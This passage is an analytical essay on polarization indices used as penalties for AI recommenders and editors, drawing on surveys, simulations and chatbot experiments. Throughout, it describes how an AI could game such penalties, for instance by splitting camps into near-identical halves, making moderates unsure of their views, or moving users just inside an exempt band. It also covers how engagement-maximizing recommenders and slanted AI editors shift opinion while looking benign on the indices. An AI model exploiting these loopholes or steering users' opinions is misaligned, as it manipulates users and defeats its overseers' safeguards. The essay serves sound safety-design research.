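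More importantly for a penalty, the experts judged finished distributions on a coarse scale. If an AI split each of two camps into equal halves 0.01 apart, it would halve the Esteban–Ray index at α = 1, but a histogram with five bars would look the same. An AI could therefore lower the index in this way even if the index agreed closely with the experts. The experts also rated how divided a population looks, so their ratings don't show whether a higher score leads to more conflict.

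### Did American opinion polarize?

Survey researchers have argued over similar choices with real data since the 1990s. DiMaggio and colleagues used two long-running American surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Election Study, to test whether opinions on social issues had polarized since the early 1970s. They calculated the variance and kurtosis of the answers in each survey year and treated rising variance or falling kurtosis over time as polarization.

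They found this trend for abortion but not for crime, gender, race or sexual morality. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, repeated the analysis with newer surveys and again found little evidence of general polarization.

Other measures led to the same overall conclusion. According to Lee and Sobel, Yphtach Lelkes (2016) applied Sarle's bimodality coefficient to National Election Study questions from 1972 to 2012 and found no evidence of a rise. Seth Hill and Chris Tausanovitch (2015) estimated one position per person from 67 policy questions and found no increase in the variance of those positions between 1956 and 2012. Variance and the bimodality coefficient respond to very different changes, so their agreement makes it less likely that a large shift went unnoticed.

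DiMaggio and colleagues also left out people who answered "don't know". Some researchers count these people as moderates, but DiMaggio and colleagues reasoned that a lack of knowledge doesn't make someone's views moderate. They recognized that leaving them out could exaggerate polarization if moderates increasingly chose "don't know". A penalty that leaves them out could have the same problem. If an AI made moderates unsure whether they had an opinion, it would appear to have polarized everyone else.

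### The abortion question

Mouw and Sobel disputed the finding on abortion. The National Election Study offered four answers, from never permitting abortion to always permitting it, and DiMaggio and colleagues had scored them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Mouw and Sobel objected that the distances between these scores are arbitrary.

Their other objection concerned the wording. In 1980 the survey introduced a version of the question that put more emphasis on whether abortion should be legal. DiMaggio and colleagues joined the two versions into one series, averaging the two answers of each person who answered both in 1980.

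The shares that Mouw and Sobel report let readers compare the effect of the new wording with the change over time. The variance in the last column uses the scores from 1 to 4.

| | Never | Only in cases such as danger to life | If need is clearly established | Always | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, old wording | 11.2 | 46.9 | 17.3 | 24.5 | 0.96 |
| 1980, old wording | 9.8 | 44.7 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 0.98 |
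| 1980, new wording | 11.5 | 32.7 | 19.0 | 36.8 | 1.12 |
| 1994, new wording | 12.6 | 30.8 | 14.7 | 42.0 | 1.21 |

The variance rose by 0.25 between 1972 and 1994, but 0.14 of that is the difference between the two question wordings used in 1980. More than half of the apparent polarization therefore came from a change in the questionnaire. Averaging the two answers in 1980 spreads this jump over several years but doesn't remove it.

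Between 1980 and 1994, the variance, the Esteban–Ray index at α = 1 and the bimodality coefficient all rose by about 8 percent. This rise is harder to dismiss because the arbitrary scores probably aren't responsible for it. The average distance from the median also rose, and with different scores it would have fallen only if the gap between the two middle answers were more than seven times as wide as each of the outer gaps. Entropy, however, fell slightly, from 1.30 to 1.27 nats, because more people gave the most common answer. A change penalty on entropy would therefore register a small loss of diversity, even though the other measures show growing division.

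Mouw and Sobel avoided the scores by assuming that each person has an underlying attitude, that these attitudes follow a bell curve, and that the four answers divide the curve at fixed points. They then estimated whether the curve had widened, and found no evidence that it had between 1972 and 1980. For 1980 to 1994, some of their models gave some support for polarization, but the best-fitting ones did not.

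This approach avoids arbitrary scores by assuming that opinions follow a single bell curve. That curve can widen but can't split into two peaks, so a penalty based on the model would detect growing dispersion but not the formation of two camps.

### Vaccine mandates in eleven countries

The effect of an index is easier to isolate when the question and the scale stay the same. Lee and Sobel's data on vaccine mandates come from a survey that Raymond Duch and colleagues ran in late 2020 and early 2021. In each country, 1,000 to 1,500 people answered on a slider from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree).

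Duch and colleagues had sorted some of the countries into groups by looking at the histograms. They called the United States and the United Kingdom highly polarized, Australia, Brazil and Colombia somewhat polarized, and China, India and France broadly in agreement. Lee and Sobel's index gave roughly the same order but showed no clear boundary between the first two groups. At order 1, only Australia was significantly less polarized than the two countries at the top.

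France is more polarized than China at order 1 but less polarized at order 2, partly because French answers cluster mainly near 0, while Chinese answers cluster on both sides of the median.

A simpler case shows why a cluster's location matters. Suppose everyone in one country is at 0 and everyone in another is at 0.75. At order 1, both score 0 because everyone within each country agrees. At order 2, the first still scores 0 but the second scores 0.21. The second is closer to the fully divided population in the sense that none of its people would have to move the full length of the scale to produce that division.

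Under a level penalty, the order can therefore decide whether a shift raises or lowers the reward. If an AI changed opinion in a country from the French pattern to the Chinese one, the penalty would fall at order 1 and rise at order 2. Brazil and Australia also swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap at both orders, so that reversal could be due to sampling error.

### Opinions on several issues at once

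Each of these indices describes a single issue, or a single scale that combines several issues. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) argue in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* that this misses an important part of polarization, which is how people's views on different issues are related. If those views are unrelated, opponents on one issue will often be allies on another. DiMaggio and colleagues had made the same point by imagining a society in which everyone holds extreme views but chooses each one by coin flip. They expected gridlock in such a society, but not civil strife.

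To capture this, Young and colleagues use an algorithm called *k-means* to divide survey respondents into two clusters, so that people within each cluster answer as similarly as possible across all issues. They then calculate three measures:

- *Separation*: the distance between the clusters' average positions, averaged over the issues
- *Dispersion*: the average distance between people and the center of their own cluster
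- *Equality-of-Size*: the entropy of the two clusters' shares, which is highest when they are equal

In an invented example with two issues, half the population is at 0 and half is at 1 on each issue. If views on the two issues are unrelated, the clusters differ completely on one issue and not at all on the other, so Separation is 0.5. If everyone who opposes the first proposal also opposes the second, Separation is 1. The distribution on each issue is the same in both cases, so a penalty that treats issues separately would not penalize an AI for turning many overlapping disagreements into two opposing blocs, whichever index or distance it used.

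Separation also has a weakness, because k-means always finds two clusters, even in a population that has none. If there is only one issue and opinions follow a bell curve, the algorithm cuts the curve in half and Separation is about 1.6 standard deviations, so it adds no information beyond the standard deviation.

Young and colleagues applied the measures to 14 questions from the American National Election Studies between 1988 and 2024. Separation rose from 0.22 to 0.36, while Dispersion and Equality-of-Size hardly changed. The distances between self-identified Democrats and Republicans and between liberals and conservatives rose similarly. On abortion, one of the clearest examples, the two clusters had practically the same average position in 1988 and were far apart by 2024.

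The dates explain much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier studies that found no polarization. Separation was roughly flat from 1988 to 2008 and rose between 2008 and 2020, mostly after the earlier studies' data end. The variance would probably have shown the rise too. If the clusters were equally large and equally far apart on every issue, the increase in Separation would add about 0.02 to the variance of each issue on a scale from 0 to 1.

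The average positions show which side moved, which the three measures leave out. The left-leaning cluster moved steadily left, while the right-leaning cluster barely moved. On seven of the 14 issues the clusters moved in opposite directions, and on the other seven they moved in the same direction at different speeds. Separation is the same whichever side moves, so a penalty on it would not distinguish an AI that radicalized one side from an AI that pushed both sides apart.

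Outside the United States, the three measures give conflicting results. Young and colleagues analyzed surveys from 76 countries with at least two samples between 1999 and 2022. On average, Separation rose by 0.0008 a year, which suggests more polarization, but Dispersion rose by 0.0005 a year, which suggests less. Equality-of-Size showed no clear trend. They conclude that there is no clear evidence of a global increase in polarization. A designer combining the measures into one penalty would have to decide how much disagreement within clusters offsets a wider gap between them, and that decision would determine whether the combined measure showed an increase.

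## Simulation: recommenders and AI editors judged or trained by these indices

In surveys and expert ratings, an index measures opinions that people already hold. When the index is used as a penalty, it also gives an AI system an incentive to change those opinions, so testing a poorly designed penalty on real people could harm them. Several research groups have therefore tested penalties on simulated users. Other simulations include no penalty, but we can still calculate each index from their results.

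### Penalizing departures from safe preferences

In Carroll and colleagues' early proposal, a recommender shows each user a list of items, and the user picks one. Engagement depends on how well the item fits the user's preferences. The recommender never observes these preferences, and they change in response to what it shows.

They train a neural network on past lists and choices to predict these changes before deployment. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. A fixed choice model turns the estimate into a probability for each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the choices users made. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it recommend items to a simulated user, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats.

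The safe shifts in their experiments are of two kinds. One is no shift at all, so the user keeps the initial preferences. The other is the shift that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. For each one, the distance is

D = Σ (engagement with the chosen item under actual preferences − engagement with the same item under safe preferences)

summed over time. The training objective gives equal weight to engagement under the actual preferences, the initial ones and the random-recommender ones. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as maximizing R − (D₁ + D₂)/3, so it has the form U = R − w · K with a weight of one third.

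The simulated users start with similar preferences, but they choose more predictably in two regions of the preference space, so a recommender gains by moving them there. The table is based on the scores Carroll and colleagues report.

| Recommender | Engagement R | D₁, from initial preferences | D₂, from random-recommender preferences | R − (D₁ + D₂)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 | 3.2 |
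| Long-run engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 | 2.1 |
| Immediate engagement, penalty | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 | 4.3 |
| Long-run engagement, penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender concentrated users in one region. The penalty prevented this, but engagement fell by 30 percent, to below that of the unpenalized recommender that optimizes only for the next click. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight. The improvement in the last column is weak evidence that users are better off, because training maximized that quantity.

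D₁ is negative, so D isn't a proper distance. The penalized recommender raised its score by showing items that would have engaged users more under their old preferences than under their final ones.

These results assume that the designer knows how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network instead, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one. But for the unpenalized long-run recommender, which most needed a penalty, the network's estimate of the shift (D₁ + D₂) was 7.8, less than half the true value of 16.2.

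### Penalizing distance from neutral

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, apply a penalty to opinions themselves. Opinions and recommended articles both lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and the recommender minimizes

cost = −(expected clicks) + γ Σ s(xᵢ)

where γ is the weight of the penalty. The function s is zero for anyone within a band around neutral and grows with the square of the distance beyond it. In the simulations the band runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

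This is a level penalty on extremity. If the band has no width, the average penalty per person is the average of x², and

average of x² = variance + (mean opinion)²

The second term penalizes agreement on any position other than neutral. The table gives the average penalty per person for the running example and three other populations, with the variance on the same scale.

| Population | Penalty, no band | Penalty, band to ±0.5 | Variance |
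|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline B and mirror M | 0.288 | 0.038 | 0.257 |
| Split S | 0.763 | 0.175 | 0.757 |
| Collapse C | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Half at each end | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Everyone firmly in favor | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everyone mildly in favor | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A population in full agreement at one pole gets the worst possible score, the same as one divided evenly between the poles. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the measure as one of spread, but a unanimous population has no spread in Bramson and colleagues' sense of the word. A separate problem is that the band exempts mild opinions from the penalty, so the recommender could bring the penalty to zero by turning the opponents in B into mild supporters.

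Whether the penalty restrains the recommender depends on what people click on. About half of the simulated users prefer extreme content on their own side. Such a user, with opinion x, clicks on an article at position u with probability ½ + ½xu. Imagine one who comes to believe whatever the recommender shows, so that u = x. The cost for this user is

−½ − ½x² + γ · s(x)

Without the band, s(x) is x², and the best opinion for the recommender jumps from an extreme to neutral as γ passes ½. With the band, an extreme opinion remains the best until γ reaches 1. At γ = 2 the best opinion is ⅔, and it never drops below 0.5, however large γ becomes. The recommender would always gain by moving a neutral user of this kind to the edge of the band.

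The opinions of the 15 simulated users are harder to shift because they also depend on the users' contacts and initial opinions. The recommender estimated these opinions from clicks alone. As γ rose, the polarization cost fell and engagement dropped only a little. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute this to the half of users who click on anything close to their own view and so stay engaged with moderate content. They expect engagement to drop more if all users prefer extremes.

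They also tested a version that ignored the connections between users. The full version, which learns how a recommendation to one person affects others, had a polarization penalty about 9.3 percent lower and engagement about 1.3 percent higher than that version. Moderating one well-connected user can moderate several others, and a recommender that treats users separately misses this effect.

### When the reward for engagement is too large

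Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, keep the pull towards neutral and add a penalty for moving people from where they would have been without the recommender. For one user and one topic, the cost at each moment is

−w_E · xu + w_P · x² + w_D · (x − x₀)² + w_X · u² + w_F · (differences from neighbors' recommendations)²

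Here x is the user's opinion, u is the position of the recommended content, and x₀ is the opinion the user would settle on without a recommender. The first term rewards engagement, which is high when x and u are on the same side and far from neutral. The next two penalize polarization and deviation. The last two limit the strength of recommendations and keep them similar for connected users. The recommender minimizes the total of these five terms over an infinite time horizon.

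The third term measures each user's deviation from the inaction baseline defined earlier, separately for each user. With equal weights, the second and third terms together are lowest when x is x₀/2, halfway between the user's undisturbed opinion and neutral. They therefore favor moving users toward neutral, except those who would have been neutral anyway.

Mariano and Frasca show that the cost is well behaved if

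w_P + w_D > w_E² / (4w_X)

If the weights differ between users or topics, the condition uses the largest w_E and the smallest value of each other weight. For one user with opinion x, the recommendation that best trades engagement against its own cost is u = w_E · x / (2w_X), with a net gain of w_E² · x² / (4w_X). The penalties grow as (w_P + w_D) · x². If the gain grows faster than the penalties, more extreme opinions always lower the cost at that moment.

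When the other three weights are all 1, w_E must stay below about 2.83. Because w_E is squared in this condition, doubling the reward for engagement requires four times the penalty.

The condition is sufficient, so breaking it doesn't always cause trouble. Mariano and Frasca give three examples, each with one person and two topics, in which it does:

- An optimal way to recommend exists, but the person's opinion grows without limit.
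- The cost has a lowest value that the recommender can approach but never reach, so no optimal recommendation exists. The penalties on the two topics are 8 and 10, and both needed to exceed 9.
- The engagement reward exactly offsets the penalties, and opinions again grow without limit.

A single-topic version of the last example shows how this happens. Let w_E = 6, w_P + w_D = 9, w_X = 1 and x₀ = 0. The system then minimizes 9x² − 6xu + u², which equals (u − 3x)². It keeps this at zero by always recommending content three times as extreme as the person's current opinion. In the model, the person's opinion then grows exponentially. The polarization penalty still applies, but the engagement term fully offsets it. Real opinion scales have ends, so a comparable system would presumably push people to the ends and stop.

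One remedy is to penalize recommendations that are far from the user's current opinion. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds such a term and derives a new condition for the cost to be well behaved. For a single user, the term always helps, but its effect is limited. Even an enormous weight on it can only force u = x, and the cost is then well behaved only if w_E < w_P + w_D + w_X. With those three weights at 1, the term raises the limit on w_E from 2.83 to at most 3.

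All of these designs put the penalty in the objective instead of imposing a fixed limit. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) call this a soft constraint and argue for it because a correction at a single step may fail when users and the recommender keep influencing each other. They add that meeting such goals over time can improve a platform's long-run performance. However, a large enough reward can always outweigh a soft constraint, as the condition on w_E shows.

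### Indices without a trained system

None of these recommenders was trained with an Esteban–Ray, entropy or Wasserstein penalty. Each penalty on opinions or preferences is a sum over users, in which each user's term depends only on that user's position and a reference point. Such sums are convenient for training, but they don't measure whether people form groups. The loopholes in the group-based indices, such as splitting a camp into slightly different halves, are therefore still only predictions from the formulas, and these simulations don't test whether a trained system would find them.

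What the simulations can show is how much the choice of index affects the assessment of the same simulated population.

### Opinions that converge while bimodality rises

In the DeGroot model of repeated averaging, opinions converge but Sarle's bimodality coefficient often rises. Musco and colleagues explain this by separating disagreement in a network into patterns that fade at different speeds. Differences between close friends fade quickly, and differences between loosely connected communities fade slowly. After enough rounds only the slowest pattern is left, and an index that ignores how far apart opinions are, such as Sarle's, still reflects the shape of that pattern even when the remaining differences are tiny.

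Suppose two equal communities start with average opinions of 0.4 and 0.6. In each round, everyone adopts a new opinion that gives 90 percent weight to their own community's average and 10 percent to the other's. After one round, people within each community agree and the gap between the communities is 0.16. After ten rounds, the gap is 0.02. From round one to round ten, the variance falls by 98 percent and the Esteban–Ray index at α = 1 falls by 87 percent. The bimodality coefficient stays at 1, and entropy stays at 0.69 nats if the bins are fine enough.

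Musco and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 people in five communities. From five different random starting points, the coefficient rose from about 1/3 to 0.658 each time. A change penalty measured against opinion before deployment would penalize an AI for this rise of 0.32 even if it did nothing, and nearly as much as for the split S. An inaction baseline would avoid this.

Two other measures in the same analysis also rise. One is the share of a person's contacts who are on the same side of the average opinion as that person, which starts at about half and reached a median final value of 0.947 in the 100 Facebook networks. The other covers several issues at once. In the long run, people sort into two blocs on opposite sides of the average on every issue, even though the distances between their opinions shrink to zero. A variance penalty would score this as progress on each issue.

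### Individuals who move while the population stands still

A Wasserstein distance is only a lower bound on how far individuals moved. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* shows how large the gap between the two can become when a recommender shifts opinions. Each simulated user's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the recommendation. The recommender repeats the recommendation that has earned the best response so far and tries a random new one at regular intervals.

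Suppose it never tries a second one. Each user then keeps receiving the first, random recommendation and settles on

h × (initial opinion) + (1 − h) × (recommendation)

where h is the hold that the initial opinion keeps on the user. Let initial opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The table applies the paper's formulas to different values of h. Individual movement is the square root of the average squared shift.

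| h | Individual movement | Final variance | Order-2 Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | σ² | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35σ | 0.63σ² | 0.21σ |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.50σ² | 0.29σ |
| 0.25 | 1.06σ | 0.63σ² | 0.21σ |
| 0 | 1.41σ | σ² | 0 |

As the recommender's influence grows, individuals' opinions move further, but the Wasserstein distance rises only until h = 0.5 and then falls back to zero. At h = 0, every user has swapped their own opinion for a random one, yet a survey would show the same distribution as before. A Wasserstein or variance penalty would therefore penalize a system less for controlling people completely than for controlling them halfway. The distance that Carroll and colleagues use would avoid this particular problem because it compares each user with that user's own safe preferences.

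How often the recommender tries new items also matters. If h stays at 0 but the recommender tries a new random item at every step, users average over many recommendations. When their current opinion has a weight of 0.8 in each update, the final variance is only a ninth of σ². Individual movement falls to 1.05σ, but the order-2 Wasserstein distance rises from zero to 0.67σ. The penalty would therefore favor the earlier recommender, even though it moves people more.

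The distributions of initial opinions and recommendations are unlikely to match exactly in practice. They differed in the paper's simulations, and the population still tended to change least in the settings where individuals moved most. This pattern weakened as users became more attached to their initial opinions.

### More diverse or more divided

Indices conflict directly in the simulated debates of *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*. In the simulation, 200 language models play ordinary users, with profiles based on Reddit discussions, and 80 AI agents argue against the majority for 50 rounds. The table compares the 200 users' final opinions with and without the agents. For the variance, users with no clear stance count as neutral on a scale from 0 to 1.

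| | In favor | No clear stance | Against | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism, no AI agents | 89.4% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 0.39 | 0.037 |
| Capitalism, AI agents | 58.8% | 6.0% | 35.2% | 0.85 | 0.221 |
| Brexit, no AI agents | 8.0% | 81.0% | 11.0% | 0.62 | 0.047 |
| Brexit, AI agents | 29.5% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 0.66 | 0.056 |

On capitalism, the agents more than doubled the entropy and brought the variance close to its maximum of 0.25. This shift would earn a large reward if the system were rewarded for diversity, and a large penalty if it were penalized for dispersion. On Brexit, support more than tripled and opposition almost disappeared, but entropy and variance barely changed. Wasserstein-1 reflects both shifts, at 0.32 for capitalism and 0.16 for Brexit.

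### An AI editor that pulls everyone towards one point

AI can also shift opinion by slanting the posts it rewrites, without arguing for anything itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this slant on 13 contested topics, using five text classifiers to score each post before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The model's bias on a topic is the average difference between the two scores.

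When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter, its edits showed a statistically significant bias on every topic, favoring the proposition on all except atheism. A model's editing bias correlated only moderately (r = 0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to edit posts against it. Testing only stated opinions would therefore miss some of the editing bias.

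To see what such edits do to a whole network, the paper models an editor that turns an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the one opinion that the editor leaves unchanged and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original that survives. People see one another's edited opinions. Each person then combines what they see with their own initial opinion, which has weight λ. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an invisible neighbor who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

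If x̄₀ is the average initial opinion, editing everyone's posts once shifts the average by the *one-off bias*, (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀). But readers absorb the shift and write new posts, which the AI edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.9, this factor is 4.7. It is larger when people are less stubborn or the editor is gentler. A gentler editor also introduces a smaller one-off bias, so a small bias in the edits does not reliably indicate a small eventual shift.

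The paper tested this on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits that followed Gemma's measured bias. When 60 percent of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when initial opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favored the smaller side, which is when a shift is most likely to change the majority.

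A variance penalty would not discourage any of this. One round of editing multiplies every distance between two opinions by m, so the variance of the posts people see is m² times the original, whatever ν is. The variance of the final opinions in the network also doesn't depend on ν if everyone is equally stubborn, because the editor then adds the same amount to everyone's opinion.

In this example, two equal communities start at 0.2 and 0.6 and again give 90 percent of their attention to their own side. Here λ = 0.1 and m = 0.9. The table gives the final state without an AI and with each of three editors.

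| | No AI | ν = 0 | ν = 0.4 | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Variance | 0.0051 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy, fine bins | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein-1 from no AI | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Both communities end up mildly opposed without an AI, but in favor with the editor at ν = 1. The editor also lowers the variance, so a level penalty would favor using it. A change penalty with a weight of 10 would be only 0.02, and would be exactly the same for an editor that pulls people the other way or towards their own average. The Wasserstein penalty at the same weight would be 2.8 for the editor at ν = 1 and 0.1 for the one at ν = 0.4.

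This assumes that supporters and opponents are equally stubborn. If one side holds its initial opinions more firmly, the editor moves the other side more, and the variance also depends on ν. The variance could even rise if the more stubborn side stays behind.

A platform can find such a bias without waiting for population data by comparing texts before and after the AI has handled them. Tsirtsis and colleagues did something similar for the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which xAI's model Grok adds context to users' posts. They collected 1,170 of Grok's statements about 78 abortion posts, half pro-choice and half pro-life. The statements supported the post's position 35 percent of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts.

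They then removed the four guidelines in X's published instructions one at a time. Only one, which told the model to challenge mainstream narratives, significantly increased the bias. Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

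## Experiments and field data: AI's measured effect on the spread of opinion

In *DeliberationBench*, opinions were slightly more spread out after people had talked with a chatbot than before. Each of the 4,088 American participants got one of 12 topics and one of six language models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The topics covered 65 policy proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and rules for chatbots. Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, chatted for about ten minutes and rated them again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, while the control group talked with it about travel.

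The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the questions about American politics and by 0.10 on those about chatbots. In the deliberative polls that had used the same questions, it had fallen by 0.13, although the shifts in average opinion were similar.

The rise from before to after the conversation was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). A penalty measured against opinion before the conversation would count the whole rise, while one with an inaction baseline would count only the part the control group did not share. The experiment does not establish whether there was any such part, and with only about 85 control participants per topic, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

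Either penalty would be small. Assuming the standard deviation started at 3 points, the variance on a scale from 0 to 1 would rise from 0.090 to 0.097. At a weight of 10, the change penalty would be 0.07, compared with 1.25 for the split S. But this is the effect of a single conversation, and the experiment did not measure the effect of months of use.

### Spread and the gap between parties

*DeliberationBench* also reports that the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans grew by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.71). In the deliberative polls, the gap had shrunk by 0.31 points.

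The party gap and the standard deviation answer different questions, because the gap compares two group averages and the standard deviation ignores party. The gap affects only the part of the variance that lies between groups. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 3 points and two equally large parties start 2 points apart. The gap then accounts for only 1 of the 9 units of variance, and the reported changes would break down like this:

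| | Standard deviation | Party gap | Variance | Share of the change in variance due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After chatbot conversations | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.67 | 4% |
| After deliberative polls | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.76 | 37% |

Under these assumptions, nearly all the extra disagreement after the chatbot conversations is between members of the same party. This disagreement would raise a penalty on variance but barely change a penalty on the party gap.

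The paper suggests that the conversations may have failed to depolarize people because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would push supporters up the scale and opponents down, which should also widen the party gap, but only slightly. If everyone moved away from the average by enough to raise the standard deviation from 3 to 3.11, a 2-point gap would grow by 0.07. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.08 for the gap, which is too large to distinguish an increase of 0.07 from one of 0.03 or from no change. The experiment can still rule out a fall as large as the one in the polls.

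The paper's supplement sorts people into three bins: opponents (0–3), moderates (4–6) and supporters (7–10). These bins could hide some of the wider spread, since someone who moves from 7 to 10 is still a supporter.

These results complicate using a deliberative poll as the safe shift in a distance penalty. A designer who compared only average opinions would find the models fairly close to the polls and miss a difference in spread of about 0.24 points on the political questions. The paper advises against training models to match its benchmark, because a model could reach the same opinions by worse means than deliberation, or reach different ones for good reasons.

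### Chatbots that argue back

Two other sets of experiments report that chatbots reduce polarization. These chatbots were instructed to argue against participants' views, whereas those in *DeliberationBench* were only discussion partners. The experiments also use a different index.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes). Participants then talked for up to six minutes with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Walter instructed one version to persuade them to choose 4 and the control version to validate their opinions.

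The main index was the average distance from 4. The persuasive chatbot reduced it by 0.39 points relative to the control group, and an effect was still detectable a month later. Most people in both groups did not change their answer.

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total. Participants rated four issues, such as gun regulation and the budget deficit, on 11-point scales. A chatbot then argued against each person's most extreme opinion, either bluntly or while acknowledging that person's views. A control group chatted about firefighters. The index was again the distance of a rating from the scale's midpoint, from 0 to 5.

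Across all groups, including the control group, the average distance fell from 4.09 to 3.54 in the first experiment and from 4.05 to 3.42 in the second. Only part of that fall was due to the arguments. The pooled effect relative to the control group was about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points, which implies that the control group, who talked about firefighters, also moved inward by perhaps 0.4 points. We should expect this when researchers select each person's most extreme answer, because some of those answers are extreme partly by chance and will be milder the second time. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly. The polite and blunt chatbots moved opinions about equally, but the polite one, when it also asked questions and paraphrased, made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them.

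### Distance from the middle and spread

An opinion's distance from the midpoint depends only on that opinion, while the spread depends on how opinions differ across the group. Both fall when people on both sides move toward the midpoint, but one can also rise while the other falls.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) uses a third index, which counts any movement towards the opposite side as depolarization. In the experiment, 527 Americans argued with a chatbot or wrote an essay. Those who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. Among people who had to argue against their own view, the chatbot and essay groups did not differ significantly. Only 58 participants wrote essays, so the comparison is rough.

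Here are the three indices for four invented shifts on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Shift | Average distance from 4 | Average movement towards the other side | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 2 and half at 6 move to 3 and 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Everyone is at 6, then half move to 4 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| Half at 2 and half at 6 change places | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Half at 3 and half at 5 all move to 7 | +2 | 1 | −1 |

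All three indices give the same result for the first shift. In the second, an AI breaks up a consensus, which counts as depolarization on Walter's index and the index that Zhu and colleagues use, but as more dispersion on the standard deviation. In the last, moderates on both sides all move to the same extreme, which would count as polarization on Walter's index and as the opposite on the other two.

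In Hruschka and Appel's first experiment, the standard deviation of people's distances from the midpoint rose from 1.07 to 1.49 as the average distance fell. These distances ignore which side of the midpoint people are on, so their standard deviation doesn't measure the spread of opinion. But together with the average distance, it limits what that spread could have been. The average squared distance from the midpoint is the squared average distance plus the squared standard deviation, which is 17.9 before and 14.8 after. It also equals the variance of opinion plus the squared distance of the average opinion from the midpoint, so the variance of opinion was at most 17.9 before and 14.8 after.

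The measured distances are consistent with either a 9 percent fall in the spread of opinion or a 39 percent rise. If the two sides balanced, so that the average opinion was at the midpoint both times, the standard deviation fell from 4.2 to 3.8. If everyone was on the same side and stayed there, it rose from 1.07 to 1.49. The truth is probably closer to the balanced case, because the first experiment included both Democrats and Republicans. However, each person discussed a different issue, so the pooled figures do not describe the distribution of opinion on any one issue.

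There is better evidence that the spread fell in Walter's first experiment. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points but did not change in the control group. The final distributions of the treatment and control groups also differed. The test statistic of 0.119 and its p-value fit a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference in cumulative shares. With opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, this would put the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups between 0.02 and 0.12. No such distance shows whether opinion became more or less polarized.

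### Who is missing from the sample

Walter excluded everyone who initially chose the midpoint, since the chatbot would have had nothing to persuade them of. The midpoint was the most common answer, so the effect on the whole population would be smaller. If 30 percent of people started at the midpoint of 4 and stayed there, the average effect would be 0.27 points instead of 0.39.

The exclusion can also make diversity, as measured by entropy, appear to rise when it has fallen in the whole population. Suppose a sample is spread evenly over the six positions other than 4, and a chatbot moves a tenth of the people at each position to 4. Entropy in the sample rises from 1.79 to 1.94 nats, because the sample now occupies a seventh position. But if the sample is 70 percent of a population and everyone else is at 4, entropy in the population falls from 1.87 to 1.79 nats.

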